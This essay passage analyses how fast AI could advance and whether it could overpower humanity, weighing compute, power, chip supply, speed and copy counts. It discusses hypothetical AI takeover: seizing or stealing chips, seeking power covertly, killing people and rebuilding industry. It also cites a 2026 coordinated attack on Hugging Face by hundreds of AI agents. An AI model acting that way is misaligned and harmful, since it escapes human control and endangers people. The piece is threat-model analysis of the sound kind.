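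A loop that has passed the threshold may look no different at first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a "reproduction number" for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When this number is above 1, improvements compound from one generation to the next. The paper finds that AI research can pass this point before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can be rapid even when research has not passed it. In the example with r = 1.2, the second doubling takes only 11 per cent less time than the first, which would be very hard to detect in noisy data. The lack of a sustained doubling in pace is therefore weak evidence that the threshold is still far off.

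Acceleration can also be temporary. AI may be much better at improving some parts of its software than others, such as the code that runs calculations on a chip. If that code already uses half of the chip's capacity, perfecting it can only double the speed. If two parts of a program each account for half of its computation, making one of them infinitely efficient only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI progress could speed up in easily tested fields such as programming and mathematics long before it does elsewhere, in which case a real acceleration might have little effect on the wider economy.

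### The gain each scenario needs

To compare scenarios, it helps to fix a target. Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when an improvement is worth as much as twice as many AI researchers. A thousandfold gain would thus make the same chips worth a thousand times as many researchers. Nobody knows whether this would be enough to overwhelm humanity, but it would clearly be a very large change. On their estimates, software had recently been doubling every three months by this measure, so an eightfold jump in pace would make the first doubling take about 11 days. (Training efficiency had been doubling only about every six months, so the comparison with Forethought's ceilings is loose.)

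An overnight takeoff would have to fit ten doublings into a day. If r stays at 1.2 and p is 1, software would have to improve by about 11 orders of magnitude before it was advancing that fast. The ten doublings would add about three more, and the total of 14 is near the top of Forethought's range for all possible software improvement. If r stays at 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, a total of about five orders of magnitude would be enough. Under the more realistic assumptions that r falls from 3.6 and p is 0.3, the fastest doubling would take about half a day if the ceiling is 12 orders of magnitude up, and more than two days if it is six. The fastest scenarios therefore depend on either a lot of room for software to improve or unusually high returns.

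A takeoff over several months depends much less on the ceiling. With r falling from 1.2 and p at 1, a thousandfold gain takes about 12 weeks under a ceiling of 12 orders of magnitude and about 16 weeks under a ceiling of six. If software can improve by only three orders of magnitude, it takes about five years. Adding better chips slows the process, because factories need time, but software then has to contribute less. Building more chips could provide the whole gain with no improvement in efficiency.

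| Scenario | Gain needed to reach the target | Main condition | Forethought's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight, on existing chips | About 14 orders of magnitude if r stays at 1.2, about 5 if it stays at 3.6 | Training and experiments have to speed up as much as thinking does | 12 |
| Software only, over months | 3, with room for about 6 so that returns don't fall too soon | r above or close to 1 on fixed chips | 12 |
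| Software with better chips, over years | 3 in total, of which conventional chips could supply about 2.3 | Faster design and manufacture of chips | 18 |
| Full industrial expansion, over years or decades | None in efficiency, if the number of chips grows a thousandfold | Power, factories and money | 23 with energy captured on Earth, 32 with all the Sun's output |

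## Arithmetic of scale: what power, speed and copies give without better efficiency

The last of those scenarios needs no gain in efficiency. Suppose the brain is as efficient as any machine can be, so that no computer will ever do a brain's work on less than about 20 watts. An AI could still use far more power than that. A brain has to fit in a skull and run on energy from food, while the largest data centres can already draw about 50 million times as much power as a brain.

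### A brain the size of a factory

This was habryka's main reply to Cannell in the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. He argued that very little of the energy people produce goes into running brains, so a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory and quite easily outcompete or destroy humanity. He thought one power plant would probably be enough, and that 10 to 30 orders of magnitude were available without packing hardware more densely. That range is generous, since a one-gigawatt plant produces 100 million times the power of a 10-watt brain (eight orders of magnitude), and even the Sun's whole output is less than 26 orders of magnitude above a brain's power.

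Another commenter, Vaniver, similarly pointed out that a bird may use less energy per mile than a jet, but the jet is faster and carries passengers.

Cannell called habryka's claim ridiculous and did the calculation for 2023. A one-gigawatt plant could power a data centre with about a million GPUs, but it would cost over $100 billion, and Nvidia would have to grow about tenfold to supply it. He also doubted that even 100,000 copies of the best model it could train would easily disempower humanity.

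Data centres of that size now exist. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. That is more than the city of San Diego uses on average. About 80 per cent of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Cannell was right that nobody could build one quickly, but it took only three and a half years.

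A single factory-sized mind would be much harder to make than a factory full of ordinary ones, because training it would take far more computation. One commenter estimated how much from the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide training computation between a larger model and more data. Model size and data should grow in proportion, so a factory-sized model, 10,000 times larger, would also need 10,000 times as much data, and therefore 100 million times as much computation. If a human-level AI takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, the factory-sized one would take 10³⁶.

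According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world had the equivalent of over 15 million H100 chips in January 2026. Those chips would need about two million years. The commenter expected AIs only moderately smarter than people to make human labour obsolete long before anyone trained a factory-sized mind.

Following the Chinchilla laws may not be the only way to scale. Cannell points out that the brain is a very large network that trains on one lifetime of data. If the training data didn't grow, the larger model would need 10³² FLOP, or about 200 years on the same chips, but it might not learn much more than the smaller one.

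### How many minds a data centre could run

Once a company has trained one human-level AI, it can run another copy with more hardware and no further training. The table shows how many copies each of three power supplies could run, under three guesses at how much power one mind would use.

| Power per mind | New Carlisle (1,037 megawatts) | All AI chips sold as of 2025 (about 30 gigawatts) | All the world's electricity (5 terawatts, Cannell's upper figure) |
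|---|---|---|---|
| 20 watts, as in a brain | 52 million | 1.5 billion | 250 billion |
| 1 kilowatt | 1 million | 30 million | 5 billion |
| 20 kilowatts | 52,000 | 1.5 million | 250 million |

Epoch AI's 30-gigawatt estimate includes cooling and other overheads. Colossus 2, second in Epoch AI's November ranking at about 946 megawatts, could run 47 million, 950,000 or 47,000 minds.

Nobody can build the 20-watt machine in the first row, and Cannell says building it would take enormous progress in hardware. One kilowatt is roughly what a high-end chip and its share of the server draw, and *Brain Efficiency* suggests that one chip per mind might be enough. A 2021 GPU had the processing power to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Holding one such network would therefore take about 1,000 GPUs, but together they could run 1,000 copies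 of it at once.

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates that OpenAI had enough hardware to run tens of millions of digital workers using existing AI, though only on a narrow set of tasks. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents based on leading models at once. The first AI to match human experts may need much more computation than these agents, especially if it relies on long reasoning to do so, in which case there would be far fewer copies of it at first.

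### What a mind would cost

Steven Byrnes argued that if an AI matched a person while using a thousand times the power of a brain, as in the bottom row of the table, its electricity would still cost well below his local minimum wage. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 20 kilowatts costs $2 an hour, and the American federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour.

The chips would cost more than the electricity. In 2023 Cannell put the price of a flagship GPU at about $27,000. If each GPU draws a kilowatt, a 20-kilowatt machine needs 20 of them, which cost $540,000. Spread over four years of continuous use, that is about $15 an hour, and electricity brings the total to about $17. Byrnes's machine would therefore cost too much to replace a cleaner, but it would be a very cheap replacement for a scientist.

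Cannell's own estimate was lower. He thought renting enterprise GPUs for one agent would cost about $20,000 a year, giving AI perhaps a tenfold cost advantage over programmers and researchers, but little or none over low-paid manual workers. He added that if human-level AI appeared suddenly, GPU prices would soar until chip factories caught up. This would delay the spread of AI workers but give chipmakers a strong reason to expand.

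Byrnes expected the world to run out of GPUs long before it ran out of electricity, and Cannell largely agreed. He thought energy wouldn't be an especially tight constraint on early human-level AI but would be on a superintelligence. He noted that all the world's electricity could run only 250 million AIs at 20 kilowatts each. That is still many times the number of professional researchers alive today.

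### How quickly more chips could arrive

An AI that can't use its chips more efficiently has to get more of them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that a single company in Taiwan makes almost all of them and that demand still exceeds supply. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, quarterly sales would grow tenfold in about two and a half years and a thousandfold in about seven and a half. OpenAI has grown somewhat faster, with its computing hardware using about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*.

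Stealing chips would be quicker, but there may not be enough to steal. Cannell, who runs a large GPU rental marketplace, thinks it is largely unrealistic for an AI to get even ten times more chips by renting or hacking. Recent figures support his view if the AI already controls all of a leading company's chips. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Seizing every other AI chip in the world would have multiplied that computing power by only about nine. But an AI that started with 1 per cent of OpenAI's chips could increase its computing power almost a hundredfold by taking the rest of the company's chips.

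Over a longer period there is much more room. Forethought estimates that chip production could grow by about 5 orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth:

1. Data centres use 1 to 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for 10 to 20 per cent of that. AI chips therefore use 0.1 to 0.3 per cent.
2. Their share could rise about a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 per cent.
3. Solar power on Earth could raise the economy's total energy capture about 3,000-fold.

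Multiplying the last two gives 300,000, which is closer to 5.5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's output in space would add about 9 more. The solar figure is a physical ceiling, not a forecast. The world uses about 20 terawatts, so 3,000 times as much would be most of the sunlight that reaches the ground.

If production somehow kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a 300,000-fold increase would take about 14 years. It would take longer without better chips, which account for part of the present growth. Even so, over a few decades an AI could gain about as much from more factories and solar panels as Yudkowsky's half-a-million figure seemed to allow from better efficiency.

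### Trading power for speed

More power could also make one mind faster. Under the trade-off described in *Brain Efficiency*, a brain-like machine running at a million cycles a second, a thousand times the brain's top rate, would use about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as one server rack. If the machine were the size of a brain, it would produce about as much heat per unit of surface area as a GPU. Cannell estimates that even at the very low voltages the brain uses, transistors could switch millions of times a second, which is fast enough for such a machine.

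A mind running a thousand times faster than a person would do a year's worth of thinking in under nine hours and a 40-year career's worth in about two weeks. No person could match it at work that needs only thought, even if it were no cleverer than an ordinary expert.

On this trade-off, speed doesn't increase the total thinking a data centre can do. If a mind running at human speed uses 10 watts, New Carlisle could run about 104 million minds at human speed, 104,000 at a thousand times human speed, or 104 at a million times. Each option gives about 104 million years of thought per year.

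The fastest option, a billion cycles a second, would probably fail because the machine would have to be too small to cool. A signal in a wire travels about 150 metres in a millionth of a second, so a machine running at a million cycles a second could fill a large building and still send a signal across it in every cycle. At a billion cycles a second, the signal travels only 15 centimetres per cycle. A machine that small would have to get rid of 10 megawatts of heat, and if the machine were spread out to cool it, signals would take more than one cycle to cross.

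Present AI is much faster than people in some respects. Cannell estimates that GPT-4 trained on more than 100 human lifetimes of experience in about three months, which is roughly 10,000 times human speed. This speed-up applies only to training, where the text already exists and chips can work on many parts of it at once. When a model writes something new, each word depends on the ones before it, so adding chips helps much less.

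### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways for a mind to be far beyond ours. A speed superintelligence can do everything a person can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly cleverer. More power and chips can clearly provide the first two, but it is harder to tell whether they can also provide the third.

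A fast mind still has to wait for physical processes. To a mind running at a thousand times human speed, a one-day experiment would seem to take nearly three years, and a five-year clinical trial would seem to take 5,000. The mind could use that time to design better experiments, so it would need fewer of them, but it couldn't make cells grow faster. For similar reasons, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that by 2030 the physical parts of scientific research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts.

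Large groups run into other limits, because some work has to happen in sequence and members duplicate each other's efforts. Davidson and Houlden use a parallel-work exponent of 0.3, which means that ten times as many researchers only double the pace of research. Copies also need the same chips as the experiments they propose. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if an AI researcher's ideas are no better than the best human researcher's, a company short of computing power should run no copies and use all its computing power for experiments. This follows if people already produce more good ideas than the company can test, which may be true at a leading AI company but is less likely in mathematics.

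Cannell adds that training is so expensive that there will be many copies of only a few minds. A million copies of one model may all miss the same mistake. But copies don't compete for promotion, and they can read every relevant paper and exchange results much faster than people can. They can already act together to some extent, as hundreds of AI agents did in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

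A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* asked whether 1,000 Einsteins would contribute more to science than 10,000 average scientists. The commenter guessed that 1,000 scientists from the top 4 per cent would contribute less than 500 such scientists and 100 Einsteins, which would make each Einstein worth more than five of the others. The commenter was about 90 per cent sure of this for theoretical physics but 60 per cent sure for chemistry.

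Cannell found these guesses plausible. He thinks some programmers are about ten times as productive as others, partly because they are more intelligent, but also because they started young and concentrated for longer. If he is right, speed can improve the quality of a mind's work, because a fast mind could fit in many more years of practice. Speed would help most where practice gives quick feedback, as in programming.

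### What ten times the computation buys

More computation can also produce a better model. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies that ten times as much training computation adds about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is almost as large as the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which may have made Anthropic's staff up to four times as productive.

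So ten times as much computation adds 15 points, which is a large gain, but each further 15 points takes ten times as much computation as the last. A thousandfold increase would add 45 points if the line stayed straight far beyond the data, though no one knows what a model with that score could do.

A better model also takes more computation to run. Under the Chinchilla laws, a model trained with ten times the computation is about 3.2 times as large. A company with ten times as many chips could therefore run ten times as many copies of its old model, or only about three times as many copies of the better one.

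In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell estimates that humans had about ten times the training computation of earlier primates, mostly because their brains were three times as large and their childhoods three times as long. On his account, this was enough for language to emerge. If he is right, ten times the computation can make an enormous difference without any improvement in neurons.

### Surpassing people, overpowering them, and doing it overnight

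AI can surpass any person without being more efficient than the brain, which Cannell regards as obvious. A rack of hardware that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would be enough, and so would a large team of copies.

As far as anyone can tell, AI could also overpower humanity without better efficiency, but it would need much more than computing power. It would have to control factories, weapons or people. Byrnes thought that 5,000 brains' worth of chips would be plenty for a takeover, since Hitler and Stalin each took over a large part of humanity with one brain. But each of them had millions of followers and an existing state, so their example is better evidence of how one mind can get others to work for it than of how many minds a takeover needs. Cannell thinks an AI that could clearly overpower humanity would need more intelligence than humanity has, and hence a great deal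 of energy. He probably sets the requirement too high, since groups have often conquered larger and equally intelligent ones.

The claim that "AI can do so overnight" may need an efficiency gain, because nobody can build chip factories overnight. The size of the gain depends on how many chips are already available. Suppose a company uses 10²⁸ FLOP over three months to train the first human-level AI. That takes about 1.3 million chips, each running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If one chip can run one mind, the company could run more than a million copies on the day training ends. Going from zero to a million human-level AIs would therefore need no efficiency gain, but going from a million to a billion within days would.

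That gain would have to come from software, since better chips also need factories. Cannell lists four developments that would make a fast takeoff more likely, none of which requires hardware more efficient than a brain: evidence that matching the brain takes relatively little computation, breakthroughs in training across scattered data centres, many more GPUs available to rent, and faster improvement in chips.

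### The risk that Cannell expects

Cannell thinks people are in danger from AI even if the brain is efficient. He writes that most of his readers will probably die when they can no longer afford the technology that keeps them alive, and that if AI does cause human extinction, it will probably do so by gradually outcompeting people in the economy. An AI can wait for this to happen because it doesn't have to die of old age.

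Cannell expects people to remain useful long after AI takes over most well-paid intellectual work, because a human body is a very energy-efficient general-purpose robot. Even an AI with bad intentions would therefore have reason to keep people alive, and would probably seek power covertly. Byrnes is less reassured, and imagines an AI that kills everyone and then spends decades rebuilding industry with a few robots. If chip factories proved too hard to run without people, it could grow brains in vats instead, each far larger than a skull allows and cooled by water at 1 °C. Cannell answers that such brains would take years or decades to train, which makes them useless for a sudden takeoff. But they would still suit the patient AI in his own scenario.

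Machines could also compete with people economically without beating the brain's efficiency. A machine that only matched it would use about $18 of electricity a year, so once such machines were cheap to make, few people could earn a living by thinking. Long before that, the price of existing AI could fall very quickly. The cost of a given level of performance in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to a report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. If the price of Byrnes's 20-kilowatt mind fell as fast, it would go from $17 an hour to ten cents in two years.
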